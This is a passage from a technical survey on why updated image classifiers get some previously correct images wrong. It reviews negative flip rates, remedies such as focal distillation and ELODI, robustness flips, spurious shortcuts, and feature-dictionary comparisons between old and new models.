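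Accurate models have fewer errors of any sort, so a comparison between models of different quality needs a correction. The relative negative flip rate divides the ordinary rate by what one would expect if the two models made their mistakes independently:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1 - \text{ER}_{\text{old}})\,\text{ER}_{\text{new}}}$$

where ER is the error rate. In the example, independent mistakes would give 0.80 × 0.18, or 14.4%. The actual 4% is about 28% of that, so the two models mostly fail on the same images.

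### What a new random seed does

The measure comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared publicly available ImageNet classifiers, from the early AlexNet to much larger networks such as ResNet-152, and found negative flips in every update between them. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152 greatly lowers the error rate, but about 3% of the test images went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly.

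Two ResNet-152 models that differed only in their random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues assume that half of these are negative flips, which are images the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, so they put the negative flip rate at 5.2%. Because the accuracies are equal, this is correct if exactly one model is right on each of these images. The rate is lower if both models get some of them wrong in different ways. Yan and colleagues' measurement on the smaller ResNet-18 doesn't depend on this assumption. Training it twice on the same data changed the error rate from 30.24% to 30.29%, and 6.44% of the images were negative flips.

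An engineer who retrains a model without changing anything can expect about one image in sixteen to go from right to wrong. Before attributing a set of flips to the latest training data, the engineer should therefore measure how many flips a second run on the old data causes. This check is the behavioural counterpart of analysing the same model's mechanisms twice.

Yan and colleagues also tested more realistic updates on ImageNet. The last two columns give the results with their remedy, focal distillation, using whichever of its two variants caused fewer flips.

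| Update | Error rate, old → new | Negative flips | Negative flips with the remedy | New error rate with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again | 30.2% → 30.3% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 30.2% → 25.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.2% → 22.9% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 23.5% |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.6% → 23.7% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 24.8% |
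| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.3% → 23.7% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 24.1% |

In the last row, the test covers only images of the original 500 classes. The new model has twice as many labels to confuse them with, so some loss is hard to avoid.

An updated model can get worse on particular images even if it starts from the same weights as the old one. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the same ImageNet weights on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 7.8% of the test images were negative flips, which the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. Fine-tuning the old model itself, instead of training its replacement from scratch, also left some negative flips.

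### Copying the old model where it was right

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Applied to an update, it pulls the new model towards the old one, including the old one's mistakes. Focal distillation pulls harder on the images that the old model got right. It adds this term to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i^{\,\text{old}} = y_i)\big] \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert f^{\text{new}}(x_i) - f^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

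The vectors $f^{\text{new}}(x_i)$ and $f^{\text{old}}(x_i)$ contain the class scores that the new and old models give image $x_i$. (The other variant compares probabilities instead.) With the recommended $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, an image that the old model classified correctly counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

In the ResNet-18 experiment, focal distillation needed both weights to reduce negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%. Ordinary distillation ($\beta = 0$) reduced them to 3.9%, and ignoring the old model's mistakes ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) reduced them to 5.3%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the correct part. With $\beta = 20$, the error rate rose to 33.6% and the benefit disappeared.

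This kind of remedy could also preserve a harmful shortcut. In the hummingbird example, the old model gave a bird at a feeder 10 points, 4 of them for the feeder. A penalty for departing from 10 encourages the new model to keep those 4 points, so it will probably still label empty feeders as hummingbirds. The negative flip rate doesn't count these errors, because the old model made them too.

### Averaging out the seed

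An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are averaged. Yan and colleagues found that replacing one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18s with another caused only 1.7% negative flips, although the two were trained independently. Adding members beyond the first few stopped lowering the error rate but continued to reduce negative flips.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explain this by treating the scores for an image as random, since they depend on the seed. If a single model's scores vary around an average $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$ (a matrix that describes how much they vary and how they vary together), the difference between an old and a new ensemble of $m$ models each has approximately the distribution

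$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}},\ \frac{\Sigma_{\text{old}} + \Sigma_{\text{new}}}{m}\right)$$

When the two ensembles have the same architecture and training data, the averages are equal and the difference in scores shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The averages still differ if the architectures do, and some flips remain. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18s and found that the differences in scores followed this pattern on the images they examined.

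As a rough illustration, suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 1 point in the old model, and an update changes this lead by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The image becomes a negative flip about 31% of the time. Averaging 16 old models and 16 new ones reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance of a flip to about 2%.

Running 16 models on every image usually takes too much compute. ELODI therefore trains eight models, averages their class scores, and trains a single model to match the ten highest averages for each image. Engineers deploy only the single model. In an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ELODI reduced negative flips from 4.30% to 2.11%, close to the 1.95% for the full ensembles, and reduced the new model's error rate from 24.7% to 23.1%.

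Unlike focal distillation, this remedy doesn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency, but it requires training nine networks for every version. The 2.11% figure also applies only if engineers prepared the old model in the same way. But the new model doesn't have to imitate any particular predecessor. Over a chain of updates from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, each step caused about 2.2% negative flips.

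### Making room for new classes

Adding classes causes more flips than most other updates, and Margin Preserving Training is a remedy designed for this case. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. The margin of an image is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival,

$$\gamma(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

and a negative margin means that the model gets the image wrong. New classes crowd the old ones and reduce their margins. Dogs, for instance, reduce the margins of cats.

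The method adds a constant $k$ to the scores of all new classes during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose "cat" is an old class and "dog" a new one. With $k = 1.5$, the score for "cat" on a photograph of a cat has to exceed the score for "dog" by an extra 1.5 points to get the same training loss, so the model learns a larger margin for cats. Removing the constant after training puts the new classes at a disadvantage. To limit the damage, Ricci and colleagues add focal distillation from two models, the old one and a separately trained one that covers all the classes.

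The tests used half of a dataset's classes for the old model and all of them for the new one. These are the ImageNet results for ResNet-18. The error rates for new classes can be calculated from the other two error rates because both halves contain the same number of test images.

| Method | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25.6% | – | – | – |
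| Ordinary retraining | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| Focal distillation | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| ELODI | 27.3% | 37.0% | 32.1% | 7.6% |
| Margin Preserving Training | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% | 6.1% |

Margin Preserving Training has the fewest flips, and its overall error rate is about the same as with ordinary retraining. But it does 3.5 points worse on the new classes, which can't be seen from the overall figure. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3%, and the same calculation gives a loss of almost 5 points on the new classes. An operator who added the classes because users needed them might not accept these losses. The comparison is also somewhat unfavourable to ELODI, because the old model had ordinary training.

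Ricci and colleagues took a vision transformer with ImageNet weights and trained only its output layer, first on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on all of them. Ordinary retraining caused 7.1% negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong), and their method reduced this to 3.3%. The embeddings stayed the same, so confirming that a new model still contains the old features doesn't show that it will still make the same predictions.

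### Losing resistance to altered images

Resistance to adversarial attacks can also decline on particular images while it improves on average. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call an image a robustness negative flip if their attack finds no small change to the image's pixels that fools the old model but finds one that fools the new model. They run the attack separately against each model, because a change that fools one may not fool the other.

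They compared seven published classifiers for the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, all trained to withstand such attacks. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, between about 2% and 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. In one update, the share of images on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.6% to 40.7%, but the attack newly succeeded on 6.3% of the images.

Over ten updates, fine-tuning the new model with focal distillation, Yan and colleagues' remedy, reduced ordinary negative flips by an average of 1.6 percentage points but increased robustness negative flips by 11.1 points. The increase is not very surprising, because the fine-tuning used only unaltered images and the models had acquired their robustness from altered ones. Including altered images in the fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.2 points.

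Angioni and colleagues' own method also uses altered images, but it distils from the new model in general and from the old model on altered images that the old model classified correctly. It reduced ordinary flips by 1.0 point and robustness flips by 0.18 points. The reduction in robustness flips amounts to about four of the 2,000 test images per update, so the method mostly avoids further harm to robustness. An engineer who adopts any flip-reducing method should therefore count flips on both ordinary and altered images.

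### Equal scores, different models

Many of these flips come from underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training data and score equally well on the test set. The random seed or some other arbitrary detail then determines which one training produces. The two bird classifiers that tied on a test set without empty feeders are an extreme case.

Two of the classifiers in Angioni and colleagues' comparison nearly tie on ordinary images, with error rates of 12.97% and 12.89%, but under adversarial attack their error rates are 44.2% and 40.7%. A team that tested only on ordinary images would see no reason to prefer either. But the two models come from different research groups and training methods, so the gap may be larger than a change of seed alone would produce. Adversarial changes are also a kind of distribution shift designed to cause errors, and fog or a new camera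 might separate the models less.

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks on random resamples of the same data. On nine chemistry datasets, the accuracies of two such networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while their answers differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The paper also cites D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who held the data fixed and attributed disagreement between equally good models to underspecified training.

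Ensembles trained on one sample with different seeds didn't reliably reduce this disagreement, but averaging five models trained on different resamples reduced it by 40% to 54%. ELODI's ensembles differ only in their seeds. If vision models behave like these chemistry models, ELODI may do less to prevent flips when an update adds new training photographs. But the chemistry datasets have only 304 to 4,658 training examples, and a model's answers probably depend less on the particular sample when it is trained on a million images.

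### Forecasting which images will flip

If the new model and a set of labelled images are available, running the model on the images shows which ones it gets wrong. Forecasts are useful when the labels are missing, as they are in operation, or when the new model doesn't exist yet. Without labels, comparing the two models' answers narrows down which images could have got worse, but doesn't show which model, if either, is right when they disagree. In the example with 10,000 images, the old model alone is right on 400 and the new model alone is right on 600.

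The simplest forecast is that images with small margins will flip. An update causes a negative flip when it lowers an image's margin by more than its original value, so a small drop is enough to flip an image with a small margin. Without labels, one can use the gap between the two highest scores in place of the margin.

This forecast can work well and still miss half the flips. Suppose again that an update changes margins by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and that the old model classified 500 images correctly with a margin of 1 and 7,000 with a margin of 4. About 31% of the first group will flip, or 154 images, and 2.3% of the second group, or about 160 images. A reviewer who checks only the 500 images with small margins will find almost half the flips by checking 7% of the images. A forecast based on mechanisms would have to do better than this margin-based check.

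Some real flips occur far from the decision boundary. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to tell Labradors from French bulldogs, some flipped images had been close calls, but others had been classified clearly before the update changed their scores by a large amount. Yan and colleagues used an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of each ImageNet image and found that it was relatively high for negative flips, but not high enough to separate them clearly from other images. Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong class in a flip usually ranked high in the model that got the image right. Testers can therefore use the old model's next-highest-ranked classes to list likely false positives with little extra work.

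Sheng and Lu tested ways to predict negative flips in language models over five updates. They started with the new model's confidence and measured how much each additional signal improved the prediction. These signals included the old model's margin, the difference between the two models' output probabilities, and how far the final internal activations had moved. Confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the models' probabilities more often helped with harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are the least certain because one of the two benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

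Another way to predict which answers will change after an update is to retrain once more and measure how much the additional model disagrees with the deployed one. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by this disagreement, and on every dataset it predicted changed answers better than the deployed model's own uncertainty did. The method requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

Understanding a model's mechanism could help predict flips that have a specific cause. Suppose a model classifies two photographs of hummingbirds, and the best rival class scores 3 points in both. In the first, leaves hide most of the bird, so its own features add only 1.5 points to the hummingbird score, but a feeder adds 4, for a margin of 2.5. In the second, a distant bird on a branch scores 3.4, for a margin of 0.4. The next training set contains thousands of empty feeders, and the new model no longer gives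 feeders any points. If nothing else changes, the first photograph's hummingbird score drops to 1.5 and its classification flips, while the second stays correct. Judging by the margins alone, the second would have seemed more likely to flip. Someone who knew that the old model relied on the feeder in the first photograph, and what the new data contained, could have predicted the flip before training began.

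That flip would also be a sign of progress, since the old model was right for the wrong reason, as Neuhaus and colleagues' classifier was on the cropped balance beams. Such a loss raises the negative flip rate as much as any other, and an engineer would need to know something about the mechanism, or look at the photograph, to see that it should be accepted.

Ricci and colleagues note that spurious correlations can cause flips even on images that the old model classified with high confidence. Neither they nor the other researchers discussed here predict flips from named features or circuits. Sheng and Lu's measure of internal movement comes closest, but it reduces the whole change in the final activations to one number, so it can't distinguish the loss of a feeder feature from the loss of a beak feature.

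A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could make three rankings of the 8,000 images that the old model got right: by margin, by disagreement with an extra retraining, and by reliance on features that the new training data should weaken. If the new model gets 400 of these images wrong, a reviewer who checks 800 at random will find about 40 of the errors. Counting the errors in the first 800 images of each ranking would show whether the feature-based ranking finds more than the other two, provided the researchers fix the rankings before they look at the new model's answers.

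## Which mechanisms survive retraining

Named features can be used to predict flips only if they still exist after the update, or if someone can work out how they have changed. Updates differ greatly in how much they alter these features.

### A new output layer

If engineers retrain only the output layer, the feeder direction stays the same and only the class weights change. In the invented photograph of an empty feeder, an activation of 1.6 multiplied by a hummingbird weight of 2.5 added 4.0 points to the hummingbird score. Suppose retraining lowers that weight to 1.0 and the best rival class still scores 3.2. The feeder then adds only 1.6 points, and the classifier no longer reports a hummingbird.

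An engineer can calculate this before showing the new model a single picture, but has to allow for the rival's weights changing too. For a rival class $j$, the feeder changes the hummingbird's lead by

$$a\,(w_k - w_j)\cdot d$$

points. Retraining can lower the feeder's weight for hummingbirds and still make the false positive more likely, if it lowers the weight for bees even further.

This arithmetic also assumes that the bird and the feeder contribute separately to the score. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested a similar assumption on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The score for a complete picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird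 alone and the background alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. For the worst combination of bird and background, it got 38.4% of the test images right. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the figure rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its output layer relied too much on the background.

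Their remedy is to discard the output layer and train a new one on a small set in which all four combinations are equally common. For a network trained on the usual 95% mixture, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is usually a reliable clue in that data. An engineer who removes a shortcut this way should therefore expect some negative flips.

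A new output layer can only reweight features from the frozen layers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Training only a new output layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) questions whether last-layer retraining removes every unwanted feature. The paper applies the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which include a patch that misleads the classifier. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, as the classifier mislabelled more of them as malignant.

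Engineers don't need to interpret any features to score photographs they already have. They can store the photographs' embeddings once and run each new output layer on them, which gives the exact scores within minutes. The feature weights are useful for objects that appear in few or none of the stored photographs.

### One dictionary for CLIP before and after adaptation

Learned prompts in the image encoder change its activations but not its original weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured this change with PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 directions, trained on activations from the eleventh of the twelve layers in CLIP's image encoder. The same autoencoder was applied to CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, which adds learned vectors to both the image and text encoders. Using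 one autoencoder avoids the differences between seeds that make separately trained ones hard to compare.

The comparison covers 11 datasets, including car models, flowers and satellite photographs. In each one, MaPLe had learned from a few images per class in only half of the classes. Lim and colleagues tested the trained half and the left-out half separately. For every class, they counted the image patches in which each feature was active and ranked the features by that count, using the top 50 and top 100 as cut-offs. A feature counted as kept if it ranked high before and after adaptation, lost if it moved from high to low, and gained if it moved from low to high.

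In nine of the datasets, a class kept 10 to 12 top features on average, and lost and gained fewer than 0.4 combined. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, the dataset of satellite photographs, where a trained class kept 6.9 features, lost 0.5 and gained 4.1 on average. Features also changed in DTD, a dataset of textures, where a trained class gained an average of 1.7.

Accuracy on the trained classes often rose sharply even when the features didn't change. On Flowers102, it rose from 56.3% to 88.1% with almost no features lost or gained. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changes how existing features connect to the classes. As evidence, they limited the original and adapted models to a few top features per class, and the adapted model made better use of them.

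The same results also contain regressions. These are four of the datasets, with figures for the classes that MaPLe had not trained on.

| Dataset | Features kept per class | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 11.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 66.46% | 60.63% |
| EuroSAT | 8.70 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 62.42% | 55.77% |
| DTD | 8.96 | 0.36 | 2.02 | 53.44% | 55.62% |
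| Food101 | 11.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 86.65% | 89.14% |

On StanfordCars, the top features hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, so at least 5.8% of the images were negative flips. DTD and EuroSAT gained a similar number of features, but accuracy rose on one and fell on the other. Comparing the feature counts with the accuracies therefore shows that stable features did not ensure stable behaviour. Lim and colleagues report these figures for a different purpose and don't draw this conclusion.

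Lim and colleagues measured these accuracies by running the published MaPLe weights themselves, and the size of the losses may depend on their set-up. Accuracy on left-out classes also fell on two other datasets, by less than one point, and rose on the remaining seven.

MaPLe's changes to the text encoder may explain the loss on StanfordCars. In CLIP, the text embedding of a class name serves as the class weights $w_k$. If training on half of the car names also moves the text embeddings of the other half, the scores can change even if the image features stay the same.

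The dictionary could also have missed a change in the images. It covers the eleventh layer but not the twelfth, and the counts record where a feature is active but not how strongly. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the dictionary leaves out some information that affects the answers. Removing each top feature from both models and comparing the effects on the class scores would be a better test than counting features.

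### Clean data does not remove a shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that a shortcut often survives fine-tuning on data where it no longer helps, even though fine-tuning can change every weight. They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10 and used its position to indicate the class. They trained networks on a mixture of images with and without boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without any.

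Lubana and colleagues changed one property of the test images at a time to find out what the fine-tuned networks relied on. They call two models mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes. Checking this requires altering the images but not access to the activations. The results below are for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of the images. The last column gives the share of answers that followed the box after the researchers replaced the picture behind it. Guessing would give 10%.

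| Update | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with the box in a random place | Answers that followed the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with medium steps | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small steps | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| New output layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| New output layer, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

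A team that tested the first network only on clean images would measure 75.7% and have no sign that a misplaced box could reduce it to 23.6%.

The new output layer does badly here, although a similar update worked well on Waterbirds. The difference in training data probably explains much of this. For the usual classification loss, one image changes the weights of class $k$ in proportion to

$$(y_k - p_k)\,\phi(x)$$

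where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If no image contains a box, the embeddings contain little of the box's direction, and training hardly changes its weight. Kirichenko and colleagues' new training set did contain misleading backgrounds, so relying on them increased the training error. For the hummingbird classifier, thousands of new photographs of birds on branches might leave the feeder's 4 points in place, whereas photographs of empty feeders would reduce them.

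Fine-tuning removed the reliance on the box when the training steps were large, though Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps can destroy much of what the network learned earlier. It also removed the reliance when every original training image had a box, because the original network had learned nothing else that would help on clean images.

### Testing the path between two models

Lubana and colleagues also propose a way to detect a changed mechanism from the weights. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' weights, one can build intermediate models

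$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + t\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and run each one on the test images. Suppose both models have an error of 5%, but the model halfway between them has an error of 60%. This barrier suggests that the two rely on different properties of the image. Lubana and colleagues prove the claim only for a simplified network and otherwise support it with experiments.

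The test takes little compute and requires no named features. However, it doesn't show which mechanism changed, and a path without a barrier doesn't prove that none did. It also requires both models to have the same architecture. Two networks trained separately may have the same units in a different order, so an engineer would first have to match the units.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the last row of the table, turns the test into a training method. It deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights, and penalises differences between the average embeddings of images with and without the box. On CIFAR-10, this removed nearly all reliance on the box. On CIFAR-100, 14.6% of answers still followed the box, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. The method requires knowing which images contain the shortcut, so it can't remove one that nobody has noticed. All of these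 experiments used artificial cues, and natural ones like feeders may be harder to isolate.

### Features that change for some images only

Fine-tuning can also damage useful features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used ten datasets to compare full fine-tuning with training only a new output layer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different source (59% against 66%).

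Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which a matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and a list of weights $v$ turns those into a score. A training example with the correct score $y$ changes the features in proportion to

$$(y - v^\top B x)\; v\, x^\top$$

so the response to anything missing from the training images doesn't change. The output weights, however, apply to every image.

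Suppose a network has one feature, which responds with strength 1 to a bird in daylight or at dusk. The score is this response multiplied by an output weight that starts at 0, and the correct score is 2 in both cases. The network is then retrained only on daylight photographs. If only the output weight can change, it rises to 2, and both scores are right. In full fine-tuning, the weight and the daylight response both grow until their product is 2, with the weight at about 1.25 and the response at about 1.6. The response at dusk is still 1, so a bird at dusk scores only about 1.25.

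A comparison of two versions needs images unlike the new training data as well as images like it, because the results can differ between them. The feature is unchanged and the score is wrong on the dusk photographs, while on the daylight photographs the feature has changed and the score is correct.

The distortion arises partly because the output weight starts far from a good value. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the output layer first, then fine-tune the whole network. This changes the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and raises accuracy by about 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on shifted ones. An update that continues from a deployed model's existing output layer should have a similar advantage, since that layer already fits the features. But the method also preserves harmful features. When Lubana and colleagues tested it, 70.7% of the model's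 answers still followed the box.

### Undoing and keeping parts of an update

With access to both sets of weights, researchers can test which changes an updated model needs. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, did this with CLIP models after fine-tuning the last six blocks of the image encoder. They used two opposite tests. Reversion returns one group of weights to its old values and leaves the rest of the update in place. Retention keeps the changes to that group and undoes everything else. If $A$ is accuracy, the share of the improvement that retention recovers is

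$$\frac{A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}$$

The table gives the results for two groups of weights. The attention weights in this comparison determine what information the attention heads pass on, but not which positions they attend to. The last two columns show how much accuracy falls, in percentage points, when the weights are reverted.

| Task | Accuracy, old → new | Recovered by attention changes alone | Recovered by MLP changes alone | Loss without attention changes | Loss without MLP changes |
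|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 81% | 99% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Flowers102 | 78.7% → 99.0% | 55% | 86% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0% → 97.7% | 87% | 96% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 43% | 68% | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Flowers102, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 44% | 81% | 3.0 | 12.4 |

In the chart model, the update's changes to the attention weights alone raise accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. Reverting only those changes after the full update causes no loss of accuracy, but this does not show that attention learned nothing, because the update put much the same ability into the other group of weights. Either group can largely make up for the other's absence.

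On the aircraft test images, the attention weights recovered 50% of the improvement in classification loss, while ten random selections with the same number of weights per layer recovered about 28%. The choice of weights therefore matters, but the improvement isn't confined to one part of the network.

Undoing part of an update may therefore fail to remove a new shortcut. If training has put the shortcut both in the attention weights and elsewhere in the model, restoring the old attention weights may leave the false positives unchanged. Liao and colleagues studied useful abilities, not shortcuts, so this remains to be tested. Their chart results also show why researchers should measure scores as well as accuracy. Reverting the attention weights reduced the correct class's average lead over the highest-scoring other class from 7.6 to 6.1 points, although accuracy stayed the same.

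The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, so an engineer can't assume an update is harmless because the weights barely changed. In the chart model, the attention weights that Liao and colleagues analysed changed by only about 1% of their original size.

Liao and colleagues also tried to name the changes by looking for phrases whose CLIP embeddings were similar to the main directions of change in each attention head. In 41 of the chart model's 96 heads, at least one direction matched a financial concept. They then trained on the same charts with generic phrases in place of the financial captions. Training still succeeded, but no head matched a financial concept. A search with a fixed vocabulary can therefore miss a real change if the engineer doesn't think of the right words.

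The names helped identify changes that mattered. Liao and colleagues started with the attention changes alone, then removed either the named directions or random ones. On all five tasks, the model lost more of its improvement when they removed the named directions. It lost more than half only on EuroSAT.

### Features that separate models share

A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit mechanisms from old weights, but it may learn the same features again from the same images. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) reports units that respond to the same parts of images in separately trained models, including classifiers and image generators. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts sparse autoencoders to look for directions shared across models instead of shared units.

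The simplest way to match features is to run both models on the same photographs and correlate the activations. For an old feature $i$, one looks for the new feature $j$ with the highest

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(z_i^{\text{old}}, z_j^{\text{new}}\big)$$

over all photographs. This works even if the two embeddings have different sizes, but it depends on the collection. If only three of 10,000 photographs contain a feeder, those three largely determine whether a feeder feature finds its counterpart.

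A match means that both models can distinguish feeders from other things, but not that both use feeders to recognise hummingbirds, because the new classifier may give the feature a weight of zero. Neuhaus and colleagues present evidence that classifiers trained on ImageNet make the same feeder mistakes. This is more useful because it concerns the models' answers as well as their features, and it makes the feeder a sensible thing to test in a new model trained on the same data. The prediction that a new model will make these mistakes is much weaker if its training set includes feeders without birds.

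Methods that look for features shared by the old and new models also tend to miss features that only the new model has learned. Those features matter most after an update, because an engineer already has a list of the old model's shortcuts.

### How a comparison can miss a new feature

Suppose the hummingbird classifier has begun to use garden hoses as a cue. The easiest check is to apply the old dictionary to the new model, as Lim and colleagues did. If the dictionary has no direction for hoses, it represents a hose as a mixture of other things, such as green plants, and leaves the rest unexplained.

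The reconstruction error can reveal a new direction, such as one for hoses, but the average error may barely change. Suppose the dictionary normally leaves 10% of an activation's variance unexplained, and this rises to 60% for photographs with a hose. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a hose, the average rises only to 10.05%. An engineer should therefore look at the photographs with the largest increases in error. Even this check misses the hose direction if it is a combination of directions already in the dictionary.

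A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. For each image, it finds one set of strengths but uses separate directions for the two models, minimising

$$\sum_i \left( \Big\lVert a_i^{\text{old}} - \sum_j z_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{old}} \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert a_i^{\text{new}} - \sum_j z_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{new}} \Big\rVert^2 \right)$$

while keeping the number of active features small. If only the new model has a hose feature, its direction in the old model should have a length near zero. The two models can have different architectures. But a dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and one that exists in both models reduces both errors, while the hose feature reduces only one. A rare new feature may therefore not get a place.

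Stage-wise dictionary fine-tuning starts with the old model's dictionary and continues training it on the new model's activations. Feature 17 in the new dictionary therefore starts as feature 17 in the old one, and the cosine between their directions measures how far it has turned. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how a language model changes when it learns to answer questions about images. They analysed only the language model, not the vision encoder.

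Selecting features that were active on images and whose old and new directions had a cosine in the lowest 25% left about 5% of more than a million features. This helps find candidates, but it doesn't establish how much changed, because there would be a lowest 25% even if no feature had turned by more than a degree. An engineer should also continue training the dictionary on the old model's activations and use the resulting cosines as a baseline.

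The method assumes that an update changes some features and leaves most alone. Naghashyar and colleagues found that this assumption fails for image inputs in the early layers, where many feature directions turned a long way. The dictionary trained on image inputs also left an average of 3.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.5% for text, so they used the text-trained dictionary for their comparison. The method also requires both models to have the same architecture, and a new feature has to take the place of an old one. If training splits the representation of the hose between several features that each turn only slightly, the engineer may not notice the change.

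None of these comparisons detects a change that affects only the class weights. If a new output layer raises the feeder's weight from 2.5 to 4, the activations stay the same, so every dictionary comparison finds no difference. The engineer also has to compare the features' effects on the class scores.

### What an engineer can predict after each update

The predictions below assume that someone has already identified a shortcut such as the feeder in the old model.

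| Update | What the engineer can predict | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer | The feeder's exact contribution to each class score, given its activation | How strongly feeders activate the feature in photographs from a new setting |
| Learned prompts in the image encoder | The model will probably still have the feature | Its effect on every class, especially those left out of training |
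| Fine-tuning without counterexamples to the shortcut | The model may well still rely on feeders | The size of the effect, and behaviour on images unlike the new data |
| Fine-tuning with large steps, or with many empty feeders in the data | The model will probably rely on feeders less | Whether any reliance remains, and whether other abilities suffered |
| Training from scratch on the same data | Feeders remain a likely cause of errors | Whether the new model uses them, and any new shortcuts |

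Only the first row gives a number, and the engineer can get it from the new weights without a test. The other predictions mostly help the engineer choose test photographs. None of the studies of updates used a mechanism in an old model to predict particular false positives in its successor and then counted how many occurred.

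## Whether internal features give warning of distribution shift

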